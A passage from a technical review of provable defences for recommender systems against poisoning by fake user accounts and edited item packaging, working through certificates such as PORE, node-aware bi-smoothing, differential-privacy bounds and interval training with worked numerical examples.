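When every fake user is harmless, the thinned graph has the same distribution as one made from clean data. An item with a clean probability of p therefore has a probability of at least p̂p after the attack. When at least one fake user is not harmless, the proof assumes that the attacker controls all N′ votes whenever Maya is present. If c rival items have a total clean probability of P_c, their total after the attack is at most p̂P_c + N′(1 − p̂)(1 − p_0), and the least likely of them has at most 1/c of this bound.

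The rest of the argument is the same as for PORE. At least r items from the reference set stay in Maya's list if

p̂ · p_(r) > min over c of [p̂ · P_c + N′(1 − p̂)(1 − p_0)] / c,

where p_(r) and P_c have the same meaning as in PORE's theorem.

Suppose the list has ten items, N′ = 1, and a film that Maya likes gets 5% of all possible votes, which is a quarter of the votes she actually receives. Suppose also that the ten strongest rivals together get 10%. After an attack by five fake users, the film has at least 1.87% and the weakest of these rivals has at most 1.63%, so the film is certain to stay in the list. If the method had deleted only users, p̂ would be 33%. The film's minimum would then be 1.64% and the rival's maximum 1.67%, so there would be no certificate. This comparison assumes that the film gets the same share of the votes when the base recommenders have fewer ratings to train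 on, which may not be true.

The printed theorem leaves out the factor p̂ in front of P_c, although the proof includes it. The printed version is still valid but harder to satisfy. With the printed version, the bound on the weakest rival in the example would be 2.25%, and the film would lose its certificate. If the experiments used the printed formula, they understate the method's robustness.

### Changing the number of accounts and ratings

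Both deletion rates are 0.8 throughout the table. The last column gives the largest number of fake users against which the theorem can certify any item in a list of ten, assuming that one item gets all of a user's votes.

| Ratings per fake user (τ) | One fake user harmless | All of 5 harmless | All of 10 harmless | Most fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 82% | 66% | 58 |
| 5 | 87% | 49% | 24% | 16 |
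| 10 | 82% | 37% | 14% | 12 |
| 20 | 80% | 33% | 11% | 10 |
| 90 | 80% | 33% | 11% | 10 |

Every additional fake user multiplies p̂ by the same factor. Limiting each fake user to one or five ratings helps greatly, but a limit of 20 makes almost no difference. When p_e is lower, the limit stops mattering at even smaller values. At p_e = 0.5, a surviving account with ten ratings loses all of them in about one in a thousand graphs.

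If p_e is zero, the method differs from PORE only in that it decides separately whether to keep each user instead of drawing a fixed number. With 943 users and an average of 200 kept, the extra probability that five fake users can give a rival (PORE's σ) is 0.486, compared with 0.480 for PORE.

For a given share of ratings kept, deleting only whole users gives the highest possible p̂, and deleting individual ratings as well matches it only when τ = 1. For example, when both deletion rates are 0.8, each base recommender trains on 4% of the ratings. Deleting 96% of users and no individual ratings would leave the same amount of data, but each fake user would be harmless in 96% of the graphs, however many items it rated.

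There may still be reasons to delete individual ratings. If the method deletes 96% of users, Maya receives votes from only about 4,000 of 100,000 base recommenders. If it instead deletes 80% of users and 80% of the remaining users' ratings, she receives votes from about 20,000, which tightens the confidence limits. But each of those votes uses about 18 of her 90 ratings. Algorithms that learn which films are similar are particularly affected, because they need pairs of films rated by the same person. Deleting 96% of users and no individual ratings would leave five times as many pairs.

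Lai compared deletion rates on graph classification, using the variant that ignores empty nodes. With 1,000 base models, a p_e of 0 or 0.1 worked best, because higher rates left many nodes isolated and therefore without votes. With more base models, deleting some edges helped. However, the limit on edges helps a classifier in a way that it doesn't help the recommender, because deleting genuine nodes also removes the fake edges attached to them, and the recommender version never deletes items.

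### Results on MovieLens-100k

The recommender experiment in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* used MovieLens-100k, with 85% of each user's ratings for training and the rest for testing. The base model was SAR, an item-based recommender rather than a graph neural network. Both methods recommended ten films, and the new method used 100,000 thinned graphs and a limit of ten ratings per fake user. The total probability of error was set at 1%.

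| Measure | Method | No attack | 3 fake users | 5 fake users | 10 fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified precision | PORE | 0.203 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Certified precision | Node-aware bi-smoothing | 0.209 | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| Certified recall | PORE | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Certified recall | Node-aware bi-smoothing | 0.174 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.021 |

Against three fake users, the new method guarantees an average of 0.81 liked films per list, 45% more than PORE's 0.56. Against ten, the averages are 0.18 and 0.15, a difference of three guaranteed films per hundred users. Clean accuracy is almost the same for both methods.

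This comparison is fair for fake users with at most ten ratings, because PORE's certificate covers them too. It doesn't show that the new method is better against accounts with unlimited ratings, for which deleting individual ratings adds nothing to the proof. It also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the limit, because the results table doesn't separate the effect of deleting ratings from that of other settings, such as the share of users kept. Running the method with p_e = 0 and the same share of users would separate them.

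The clean figures also can't be compared with those Jia and colleagues published for PORE. Their ensemble had a clean precision of 0.333 with a similar base algorithm, but they held out 25% of the ratings for testing. Holding out 15% leaves three fifths as many test films to find, which would by itself reduce the precision from 0.333 to about 0.20.

### Whether a limit of ten ratings is realistic

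Lai justifies the limit by noting that many attackers give each fake node no more edges than the average node in the graph, to avoid detection. In Cora-ML, one of the graphs in the classification experiments, the average is 5.68, so a limit of five is reasonable. The average user in MovieLens-100k has 106 ratings, about 90 of them in the training data, so by the same reasoning a fake user could rate 90 films, nine times the limit in the experiment. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) likewise lists close resemblance to genuine profiles as a requirement for a practical attack.

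Raising τ to 90 would make deleting ratings almost useless. For a surviving fake account to lose all 90 ratings in even one of ten graphs, p_e would have to be about 0.975, and Maya would then keep two or three of her ratings.

A certificate can still apply when a fake account exceeds the limit. Under the formula for p̂, one account with 100 ratings does no more damage than ten accounts with ten ratings each, because deleting the single account removes all 100 ratings. A certificate for ρ = 10 and τ = 10 therefore also covers one account with 100 ratings, or two accounts with 50 each. For any other mixture, one can multiply the probabilities that each account is harmless.

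A platform could enforce the limit by counting only a fixed number of interactions from each account. Since it cannot tell which accounts are fake, the cap would have to apply to every account. With a cap of ten, MovieLens-100k would lose about 89% of its training ratings before the random deletion began. The platform could cap only new accounts, but the certificate would then not cover older accounts that an attacker had bought or prepared in advance.

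Detection could also enforce the limit. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, divides defences into those that filter out malicious data and those that make the model more robust. A filter that removed every account with more than τ ratings would guarantee the limit, but τ would have to be high enough to keep most genuine users. On MovieLens-100k, τ would again be far above ten.

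### What deletion costs when data are sparse

A limit of ten is more plausible for a shop where most customers buy only a few things, but such a shop has little data to spare. Suppose a customer has made five purchases, and both deletion rates are 0.8. In the graphs where her account survives, she keeps one purchase on average and loses all five 33% of the time. She therefore receives votes in only 13% of all graphs. A product that ten customers have bought disappears from about two thirds of the graphs, and no base recommender trained on interactions alone can suggest it there. The votes will therefore tend to favour popular products. Much of this problem does not show up on MovieLens-100k because that dataset is dense.

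Classification graphs tolerate deletion better than collaborative filters do because their nodes usually have features of their own, while a collaborative filter has only the edges to learn from. On Cora-ML, a classifier that ignored the edges had an accuracy of 69.1%, and nodes injected after training could not affect it. The smoothed graph classifier had an accuracy of 73.5% without an attack and a certified accuracy of 72.9% against ten injected nodes with five edges each. These results show how little the smoothed classifier depended on the edges.

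The classification results for poisoned training data warrant more caution. For p_n = 0.9 and p_e = 0.1, *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* reports a certified accuracy of 42.9% on Cora-ML against 20 injected nodes with five edges each. The classifier theorem can certify a prediction only if more than half of the graphs are free of fake edges, but by its formula only 46% are at these settings. The reported figure therefore cannot follow from the theorem as stated. For a list of ten items, the recommender theorem requires only about one graph in eleven to be free of fake edges, so the results on MovieLens-100k are at least possible.

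### Later certificates for graph models

Newer graph certificates are mainly for classification, and Lai's 2025 thesis reports the same recommender results on MovieLens-100k. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) keeps the limits ρ and τ but assumes the attacker must use a single altered graph against all target nodes. This raised the share of certified predictions from zero to over 80% when injected nodes made up 5% of the graph.

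A collective certificate would be valuable for recommenders, since PORE and node-aware bi-smoothing both assume a separate worst attack for each user. But this certificate covers only attacks made after training. Its proof relies on a graph neural network with k layers passing information at most k steps, so an injected node can reach only part of the graph. This limit doesn't apply to a fake user in the training data, who can affect everyone's recommendations by changing the model's parameters.

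*AGNNCert* (2025) provides a deterministic certificate, which avoids the confidence limits that random sampling requires. Its tests include Amazon2M, a graph of products that customers buy together, but the task is to predict each product's category. The method tolerated arbitrary changes to up to 50 nodes and edges, and accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.68. Training took 287 seconds per pass through the data, versus 3.2 for the undefended model. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) addresses changes to the training graph, the relevant setting for fake users.

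## What can be proved about a single model trained on poisoned data

Voting certificates work because many of the models in an ensemble are trained without any given fake user. A platform that serves everyone from one model lacks this protection, since a fake user in the training data can influence every parameter. Several theorems address this case, but not all of them are certificates. A theorem may compare the average error of two training methods, or show that training ends near the best parameters for some dataset, without limiting what an attacker can do to Maya's list.

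### Adversarial collaborative filtering

Adversarial training for image classifiers alters the pictures. Matrix factorization has no pictures to alter, so adversarial collaborative filtering alters the learned user and item vectors instead. If L(Θ) is the ordinary training loss for the vectors Θ, the method minimises

L(Θ) + λ · L(Θ + Δ),

where Δ is the change of length at most ε that increases the loss most, and λ is the weight of the second term. In the first section, Ana's vector was (2, 1) and film C's was (2, 0.5), which gave a predicted rating of 4.5. Moving each vector by 0.5 against the direction of the other lowers the prediction to 2.6. If Ana likes film C, the second term pushes the model to rank it highly even after such a change.

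Training begins with some epochs (passes through the data) on the ordinary loss. After that, each step takes a batch of triples, each with a user, an item the user chose and an item the user did not choose. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors for the user and both items, and moves each vector a fixed distance in the direction that increases the loss. It then computes the loss at the new position, adds λ times this loss to the ordinary loss, and updates the original vectors to reduce the total.

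Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data in image experiments but has often raised it in recommenders. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) try to explain this difference in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*. Their theorems concern a much simpler system with a single item, which each user likes (r = 1) or dislikes (r = −1). Each user's vector u is initially drawn from a normal distribution with mean rū, where ū is a fixed vector, and standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The item's vector v starts as the average of the users' vectors, with the signs flipped for users who dislike the item. The system predicts "like" if the dot product of u and v is positive. A user's error is the probability of a wrong prediction over the randomness in the item's starting vector.

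The first theorem compares two copies of this system that have trained for the same number of ordinary epochs. One copy then trains for another ordinary epoch and the other for an adversarial epoch, both with learning rate η. The adversarial copy ends with the lower error for every user if ε is less than min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖)/(ηλ) and ‖ū‖ is much larger than σ. A second theorem extends the comparison to poisoned data, where the attacker adds fake users and chooses their vectors directly, within a limit on the size of each coordinate.

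To prove this, Zhang and colleagues compare the two updates. An ordinary step changes u to u + ηrv, while an adversarial step changes it to

(1 − ηλε/‖u‖) · u + η(1 + λ) · rv.

The adversarial step shrinks the old vector slightly and moves further towards rv than an ordinary step does. Only the direction of the result affects the prediction, so an ordinary step with a learning rate of η(1 + λ)/(1 − ηλε/‖u‖) would give the same prediction. A larger step towards rv makes the correct prediction more likely.

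The same calculation makes the theorem much less impressive, because nearly all of the proved advantage can come from doubling the step. With η = 0.01, λ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a user vector of length 2, the adversarial step is equivalent to an ordinary step with 2.005 times the learning rate. Without any perturbation (ε = 0), the factor would still be 2, because the second term of the loss would repeat the first. The theorem does not compare adversarial training with ordinary training at a higher learning rate.

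### What the error theorems leave unproved

The update to u uses r, the same rating the system has to predict, so the theorem is about how well the model fits a known rating. Maya's list, however, contains films she has not rated. A system with one item has no unrated films to recommend to her and nothing to rank.

On poisoned data, the theorem compares two attacked models, not an attacked model with a clean one. It would hold if an attack raised the error from 5% to 40% under ordinary training and from 5% to 39% under adversarial training, although the defence would be almost useless. Zhang and colleagues argue that every attack increases recommendation error, including attacks that promote an item. But in the earlier example, fake users put film X into Maya's list without changing her precision.

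Two more theorems bound how much the error falls during each adversarial epoch. The lower bound is always positive, but it can be extremely small under the theorem's assumptions. With 101 users and ‖ū‖ = 10σ, the guaranteed reduction is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. The proofs also replace the squared length of the item's vector with its average, so the bounds are approximate.

### A perturbation size for each user

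Both bounds rise with ε as long as ε stays below its limit, which is higher for users with longer vectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose PamaCF, which gives each user a separate perturbation size, ρ · c, where ρ is the same for everyone and c is the sigmoid of (‖u‖ − average length)/(average length). A user whose vector has average length gets c = 0.5, and one with a vector twice as long gets 0.73. This method follows the theory only loosely, because with many items the limit also depends on a sum over everything the user has interacted with, so an active user may have a long vector and still have a low limit.

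The experiments used three datasets and added 1% fake users to promote five unpopular items. The table shows results for matrix factorization on Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins. Each figure is the share of genuine users who had a target item in their top 50, averaged over the five targets. APR (Adversarial Personalized Ranking) is the standard form of adversarial collaborative filtering and uses the same perturbation size for every user.

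| Attack | No defence | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filler items | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.070% |
| Popular filler items | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.064% |
| Optimised against deep-learning recommenders | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.021% |
| Optimised by gradient methods (Rev) | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.079% |

Gowalla has 29,858 users, so the Rev attack got each target recommended to about 73 of them without a defence and about 24 with PamaCF. PamaCF reduced the targets' exposure in all eleven combinations of dataset and attack. Compared with the best other defence in each case, the average reduction is 49%, although the paper gives 44.92% in one place and 49.92% in another.

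APR reduced exposure in only seven of the eleven. On Gowalla, its failures are within the spread between repeated runs. But on the news dataset MIND, random filler items put the targets in 0.083% of lists with APR and 0.032% without it, which is well outside that spread. Lower error in the one-item system therefore doesn't imply less promotion in a real one. The group's earlier survey found the same problem with SASRec.

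PamaCF also improved accuracy. On clean Gowalla data, it raised Recall@20 from 11.35% to 13.48%, compared with 13.06% for APR. Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate in powers of ten, so a larger step is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the undefended baseline may have been weak, because its NDCG@20 was 7.16% on clean data and about 8.2% under the two optimised attacks, and fake users should not make a recommender better. None of the attackers had access to the target model, so the experiments did not test PamaCF against an attacker who designed fake users with the defence in mind.

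### Real-time vicinal defence

*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (Xu, Wu and Lian, 2023) leaves training unchanged and adjusts the model just before each recommendation. When a user requests a list, the method finds the k other users whose vectors are closest to that user's vector and trains the model further on their data alone. It then makes the recommendations and restores the original parameters for the next user. If most of these neighbours are genuine, the extra training should remove the influence of fake users elsewhere in the data.

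The theorem about this "unlearning" assumes a loss whose slope is at most L and whose curvature is between m and M, with m above zero. Such a loss has a single minimum. Removing one of n users moves the minimum by at most 2L/(mn), so removing users one at a time until only k remain moves it by at most about (2L/m) · ln(n/k). Each step of gradient descent on the remaining data then shrinks the distance to the new minimum by a factor of γ = (M − m)/(M + m). After I steps, the neighbours' loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at most about

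(2ML²/m²) · γ^(2I) · ln²(n/k).

(The printed theorem divides by M, but the proof multiplies by it.) If M is 100 times m, 100 steps reduce this bound by a factor of 55.

The theorem guarantees that the model will fit the k neighbours well. Fitting them would erase the attack only if they were genuine, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. In the first section, an attacker copied Ana's ratings into fake accounts, which became her nearest neighbours. With k = 12, the value Xu and colleagues use for matrix factorization on MovieLens, a dozen such accounts could make up her entire neighbourhood, and further training would then strengthen the attack. The method also measures distances with vectors the model learned from the poisoned data.

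The assumption about curvature also fails for most recommenders. Xu and colleagues call it reasonable because designers usually choose a convex loss, meaning one that never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. But the loss in matrix factorization is not convex. With a single user, a single item and one number for each, the loss (1 − uv)² is 0 at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1, but 1 at their midpoint, u = v = 0. A second theorem replaces the requirement that m be above zero with a regularization term, but it still needs a convex loss, and its bound contains a part that more training cannot reduce.

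As an empirical defence, the method often works well. Xu and colleagues added about 3% fake users, each with no more ratings than the average user. On MovieLens-1M, an attack that generates plausible profiles with a neural network got its target items into the top 50 for 99.9% of users, and the defence cut this share to 1.1%. Accuracy rose for matrix factorization and fell for NSVD, another factorization model. Against MixInf, an attack that builds fake users by blending real users' ratings, the defence cut the share only from 100% to 56%, while an older robust factorization method cut it to 2.7%. On the smaller FilmTrust dataset, the defence reduced MixInf's share only from 88.6% to 87.3%. The defence may do poorly against MixInf because blended profiles end up close to real users.

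The right k varied from 7 to 900 between models and datasets. For matrix factorization on FilmTrust it was 650 out of roughly 800 users, so the neighbourhood included most of the users. Retraining for every request also increased the time per user. On data from the review site Yelp, the time rose from 0.007 to 0.056 seconds for matrix factorization and from 0.16 to 1.27 seconds for the slowest neural model.

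### A bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy bounds the effect of every possible attack by k fake users. Its purpose is to stop a model from revealing any one person's data, but it does this by limiting how much the model depends on any one user, and that limit also applies to fake users. A training method is ε-differentially private at the level of users if adding or removing one user, with all their ratings, multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. Here ε measures privacy, not the size of a perturbation. The probabilities come from random noise, which the method typically adds to each training step after limiting each user's contribution.

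Let P_j be the probability that film X appears in Maya's list when the training data contain all the genuine users and j fake ones. By the definition, P_1 is at most e^ε · P_0, P_2 is at most e^ε · P_1, and so on. Multiplying these inequalities gives

P_k ≤ e^(kε) · P_0.

With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the factor is e, or about 2.72. If X would appear in the list with 1% probability without the attack, ten fake users can raise this to at most 2.7%, whatever they rate. The same factor limits the expected share of all users who see X. This makes the bound useful against promotion attacks, because attackers usually promote items that few people would otherwise see.

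The inequality also holds in the other direction, so P_k is at least e^(−kε) · P_0. The expected number of liked films in Maya's list is a sum of these probabilities, so with ε = 0.1 and ten fake users, that number stays at or above about 37% of its value without an attack. In the MovieLens-100k experiments described earlier, PORE's certified precision against ten fake users was about 7% of its clean precision. However, noise strong enough for ε = 0.1 may ruin a recommender with only 943 users, so the 37% guarantee could still be worse in absolute terms than PORE's 7%.

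The two guarantees also cover different things. The privacy bound applies to the chance of an outcome before the method draws its noise, but Maya sees the result of one draw, so X may be in her list even if it had only a 2.7% chance of getting there. PORE's certificate applies to the actual items in her list, with a small chance of error in calculating r.

Most practical methods satisfy a weaker condition, which allows an extra probability δ for each added user. The bound then becomes

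P_k ≤ e^(kε) · P_0 + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

In the example, δ = 0.00001 makes almost no difference, but δ = 0.001 raises the limit from 2.7% to 4.4%.

Because the bound grows exponentially, it depends heavily on ε. For an outcome with a clean probability of 1%, the bound stays below 100% for up to 46 fake users if ε = 0.1, up to nine if ε = 0.5 and up to four if ε = 1. The bound is also much weaker for methods whose privacy guarantee protects single ratings instead of whole users. A fake user with 106 ratings, the average in MovieLens-100k, then counts as 106 changes, and with ε = 0.1 this one account multiplies the bound by about 40,000.

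A strict reading of user-level privacy would also rule out personalisation, because Maya's list could hardly depend on her own ratings. One solution is to add noise only to the parts of the model that users share, such as the item vectors, and then compute Maya's own vector from her ratings. The bound on fake users' influence still holds for her list, since her ratings are the same with and without the attack. The same bound applies to honest users, so ten people who love an obscure film can raise its chance of reaching Maya by a factor of at most 2.7.

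The bound doesn't show how a private recommender performs against the attacks people actually use. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Differentially Private Recommender Systems*, Wadhwa, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) tested private matrix factorization models by injecting simulated fake profiles. Experiments like these are the only evidence when ε is too large for the bound to be useful.

Researchers can also use poisoning to check a privacy claim. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, designed poisoning attacks to measure how much privacy a noisy training method provides in practice. If one added account raises the probability of some outcome from 1% to 5%, then ε must be at least ln 5, about 1.6 (with δ = 0). Any smaller claimed value is wrong, and so is any bound on fake users that relies on it.

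### Bounding every parameter an attacker can reach

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024, revised June 2026) gives a certificate for a single model without adding noise. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter during training, and the two limits start out equal. For each batch, it bounds the gradient over all parameter values between the current limits and all changes the attacker could make to the batch. It then moves the lower and upper limits by the smallest and largest possible updates. At the end, the interval for each parameter contains every value that any permitted attack could have produced.

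To certify a classification, the method runs the input through the network with intervals in place of parameters. If one label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no attack within the budget could have changed the output. A similar rule would work for a top-N list, where a film is certain to stay in the list if fewer than N other films have a highest possible score at or above its lowest possible score.

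The attacker may either alter a limited number of examples by a limited amount, or add and remove a limited number of arbitrary examples. Arbitrary examples could produce gradients of any size, so the second case requires clipping, which caps each example's contribution. Because the budget includes removals, a platform could start from data that may already contain fake users and check whether deleting up to n examples would change a recommendation. PORE's theorem starts from clean data, so it doesn't directly cover this use.

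With simple interval arithmetic, the bounds take at most four times as much computation as ordinary training, and in Sosnin and colleagues' experiments they usually took less than twice as long. PORE, by comparison, trains up to 100,000 models.

The computed intervals grow too quickly. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, the predicted rating of a film, which starts at 3. Ten users have given the film a 4, and each training step moves θ halfway towards the average rating. An attacker may replace one of the ratings with anything from 1 to 5, so the average lies between 3.7 and 4.1. After one step, θ is between 3.35 and 3.55. For the second step, the method computes a range for the gradient and combines it with the range for θ as if the two were unrelated, although the gradient depends on θ. This gives an interval from 3.43 to 3.93, while the true range is 3.53 to 3.83. After six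 steps, the computed interval is wider than the entire rating scale, although the true range never gets wider than 0.4.

Larger batches help because they dilute the attacker's contribution. With batches of 1,000 ratings instead of ten, the computed interval is only 0.04 wide after six steps and takes 18 steps to exceed the rating scale. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. They also found weaker guarantees for problems with many labels than for regression or two-way classification. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, their method never did better than Levine and Feizi's partition ensemble, although that ensemble used 3,000 models.

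### Large embedding tables

The experiments in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* covered electricity consumption, medical images, digits and steering angles. None of the models tested had an embedding table, the part of a recommender that stores a separate vector for every user and item. These tables are difficult mainly because each vector is trained on very little data. The number of parameters is a smaller obstacle, since the extra computation is modest.

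In an image classifier, every example in a batch affects the same weights, so a thousand clean examples dilute a few poisoned ones. In matrix factorization, a film's vector is trained mainly on that film's ratings. If a film has ten genuine ratings and an attacker adds ten fake ones, half of its ratings are fake. A larger batch does not change that proportion, because it scales down the genuine and fake contributions alike. The intervals will therefore be wide for unpopular items, which are the ones attackers usually promote.

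The method also assumes the worst for each parameter separately. An attacker who can add 100 ratings to a batch has to divide them among the items, but the calculation widens the interval of every item's vector as if that item had received all 100. On Gowalla, which has 40,981 items, this amounts to about 4.1 million fake ratings. Tracking how many ratings each fake user can give to each item would remove much of this excess, but the intervals would no longer be independent and the calculation would be harder.

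Scores are even harder to bound tightly because they multiply two uncertain vectors. Suppose each vector has 64 coordinates of size 0.3, and training bounds every coordinate to within 0.01. A score can then be at most 5.8, with an uncertainty of up to 0.39 in either direction. In a catalogue of thousands of films, many are likely to score within 0.39 of Maya's tenth film. Bounding the difference between two films' scores directly would help somewhat, because Maya's vector is the same in both.

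The budget limits the number of altered examples in each batch, not in the whole dataset, so its meaning for a recommender also depends on what counts as an example. If each example is one rating, ten fake users with 90 ratings each could put 900 altered examples into a single batch. If each example is a user's entire row, the same attack alters only ten examples, but clipping then has to limit the effect of the whole row.

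*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach and uses mixed-integer programming to tighten the bounds. Mixed-integer programming takes more computation, and the exact methods described in the first section already scale poorly to models far smaller than a table of 40,000 items. The paper also connects the method to differential privacy. If the parameter bounds prove that changing one training example cannot affect a prediction, a system that adds noise to its predictions can add less.

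Parameter bounds may be useful sooner inside a voting ensemble, and Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining the two. The bounds could show which of PORE's base recommenders would keep their votes despite a fake user in their sample. However, each base recommender trains on few users, and the intervals grow fastest on small datasets.

Fine-tuning a small part of a model is closer to what the method can already do. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues trained an image classifier on trusted eye scans without one rare condition. They then retrained only its final dense layer with scans of that condition, whose labels an attacker might have changed. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them from the untrusted group. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 labels per batch were wrong. A content-based recommender could have a similar design, with a text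 or image network from a trusted source and a small scoring layer that learns from clicks. All items would share that layer's weights, so honest clicks on popular items would dilute the effect of fake clicks on obscure ones.

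## Certificates against edited features and item descriptions

The recommender certificates described so far cover changes to the training data. When an attacker instead edits the inputs to a trained model, the parameters stay fixed, so a proof only has to cover the possible inputs.

### Factorization machines

A factorization machine extends matrix factorization to inputs with many features. The input x is a long row of zeros and ones that record, for instance, who the user is, which film the model is scoring and which films are in the user's history. Each feature i has a weight w_i and a short vector v_i, and the score is

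f(x) = w₀ + Σ_i w_i x_i + Σ_(i≤j) ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ x_i x_j,

where ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ is a dot product. The score therefore adds up the weights of all the features present and an interaction for every pair of them, including each feature with itself. A positive score means "recommend".

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations for Factorization Machines*, gave the first certificate for these models. The attacker may add up to q items to the user's history, and the certificate shows that no such addition can change the sign of the score. Adding a set S of items changes the score by

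Σ_(j in S) p_j + Σ_(i≤j in S) ⟨v_i, v_j⟩, where p_j = w_j + Σ_i ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ x_i.

Here p_j is the effect of item j's weight and its interactions with features already present. The other sum contains the new items' interactions with one another, so one cannot judge each item separately. Frappe, a dataset of app use with 4,082 apps, has about 11 billion possible sets of three apps.

The certificate avoids this search by minimising the two sums separately. For a positive score, it takes the q lowest values of p_j, then the q(q+1)/2 lowest interactions among all items the attacker could add, whether or not they involve the same items. No real attack can lower the score by more than this total. For a negative score, it takes the highest values instead.

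Suppose Maya's score for a film is 1.8 and malware can add up to two of the films G, H and J to her history.

| | p | Interaction with G | Interaction with H | Interaction with J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | −0.3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| H | −0.9 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| J | −0.8 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.04 |

The two lowest values of p add up to −1.7, and the three lowest interactions are −0.25, −0.10 and 0.04. The published formula always sums exactly q terms and q(q+1)/2 interactions, but an attacker may add fewer items, so a safe bound should leave out the positive 0.04. The total is then −2.05, which would make the score negative, so there is no certificate. The recommendation is robust, but the bound is too loose to prove it. The worst real attack adds H and J and lowers the score by only 1.51, to 0.29.

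Including each item's interaction with itself in p_j tightens the bound here, and is valid because that interaction occurs whenever the attacker adds the item. The values become −0.05, −0.65 and −0.76, and only one interaction between different films remains to be bounded. The total is now −0.65 − 0.76 − 0.25 = −1.66, which certifies the recommendation. Liu and colleagues do not use this version, but it is never looser than the original.

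They also search for attacks by repeatedly adding the most harmful item, recalculating after each addition. On Frappe, two items chosen this way changed 35.4% of an ordinary model's predictions, compared with 1.4% for two random items.

To make more predictions certifiable, they train the model normally and then on the worst-case score. In the example, if Maya likes the film, the ordinary loss ln(1 + e^(−1.8)) is only 0.15. With the worst-case score of −0.25, the loss is 0.83, so training keeps raising the score. The table gives the average number of added items for which they could certify a prediction.

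| Dataset | Ordinary training | Accuracy | Robust training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frappe | 1.60 | 93.9% | 5.26 | 92.6% |
| Amazon | 1.81 | 74.6% | 7.44 | 73.5% |
| Yelp | 1.56 | 80.4% | 3.36 | 78.7% |

Another table in the paper lists the last accuracy as 77.7%. Training against four added items raised the Yelp average to 4.78 but lowered accuracy to 75.4%.

### From one prediction to a ranked list

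This certificate covers a yes-or-no prediction, and Liu and colleagues do not extend it to lists. For factorization machines, the extension is easier than the original problem. Suppose the model scores films X and Y for Maya. The interactions among the films in her history are the same in both scores, so they cancel in the difference between them. Adding film j to her history changes X's lead over Y by ⟨v_X − v_Y, v_j⟩, where v_X and v_Y are the sums of the feature vectors of X and Y.

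These effects add up, so the largest possible loss is exactly the sum of the q most negative values. The interactions in the table come from vectors with a single number each, 0.5 for G, −0.5 for H and 0.2 for J. If v_X − v_Y is 0.6, adding these films changes the lead by 0.30, −0.30 and 0.12. X stays ahead of Y if it leads by more than 0.30, however many of the three films the attacker adds.

X is certain to stay in a top-N list if fewer than N other films can overtake it. This count may be higher than the number that can overtake X at once, because two rivals may need different additions to do so.

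### How much a new cover and title can achieve

A video platform has to rank new uploads before anyone has watched them. Often, a network turns the cover, title and frames into an item vector z, and the score for user u is ⟨h(u), z⟩, where the vector h(u) summarises the user's history. The creator can change the cover and title with very little effort.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, measured the effect of such edits on MicroLens-100K, a dataset with 100,000 users and 19,738 videos. Their attack program, REAP, can put a caption or sticker on the cover, recolour or crop it, and add three hashtags to the title. It tries 120 random combinations and refines the best one with 80 more queries. Each version goes through a simulation of the video compression that real platforms apply.

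They attacked 300 new videos and aimed each at three groups of users with unrelated interests. On a model that uses the cover, title and frames, a video rose 29.2 percentile points in the rankings on average, or about 5,800 places. The share of targeted users with the video in their top 500 rose from 1.6% to 12.8%. Captions and hashtags made of random words raised a video by about 25 points, so most of the gain did not depend on appealing to the group's interests.

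Compression removed almost all the effect of pixel changes optimised with full access to a model that reads only a video's packaging. The changes put videos into the top 500 for 91.5% of users before compression and 0.6% after it.

### Limiting the cover and title in advance

A model that used only a video's frames ranked cold videos better than one that also used the packaging, with a Recall@100 of 0.1697 compared with 0.1133. It did much worse on warm videos, which already have interactions. Wang and colleagues therefore propose Evidence-First Ranking, which keeps the ordinary model for warm videos and scores cold ones mainly from their frames.

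The cold model blurs any visible text in 16 frames, averages their features and computes a vector ẑ of length 1. The packaging can then add a limited correction:

z = ẑ + γ · σ · r.

The vector r comes from the packaging, and the network rescales it to have length at most 1. The gate σ is a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to be small when the packaging does not match the frames. The platform chooses γ.

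The score differs from the body-only score ⟨h(u), ẑ⟩ by γσ⟨h(u), r⟩. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and h(u) has length 1, so ⟨h(u), r⟩ lies between −1 and 1. Since σ is at most 1, no cover or title can move the score by more than γ from the body-only score.

With γ = 0.02 and a body-only score of 0.30, the score stays between 0.28 and 0.32 whatever the cover and title. An edit can raise the score by up to 0.04 if the original cover and title had lowered it to 0.28.

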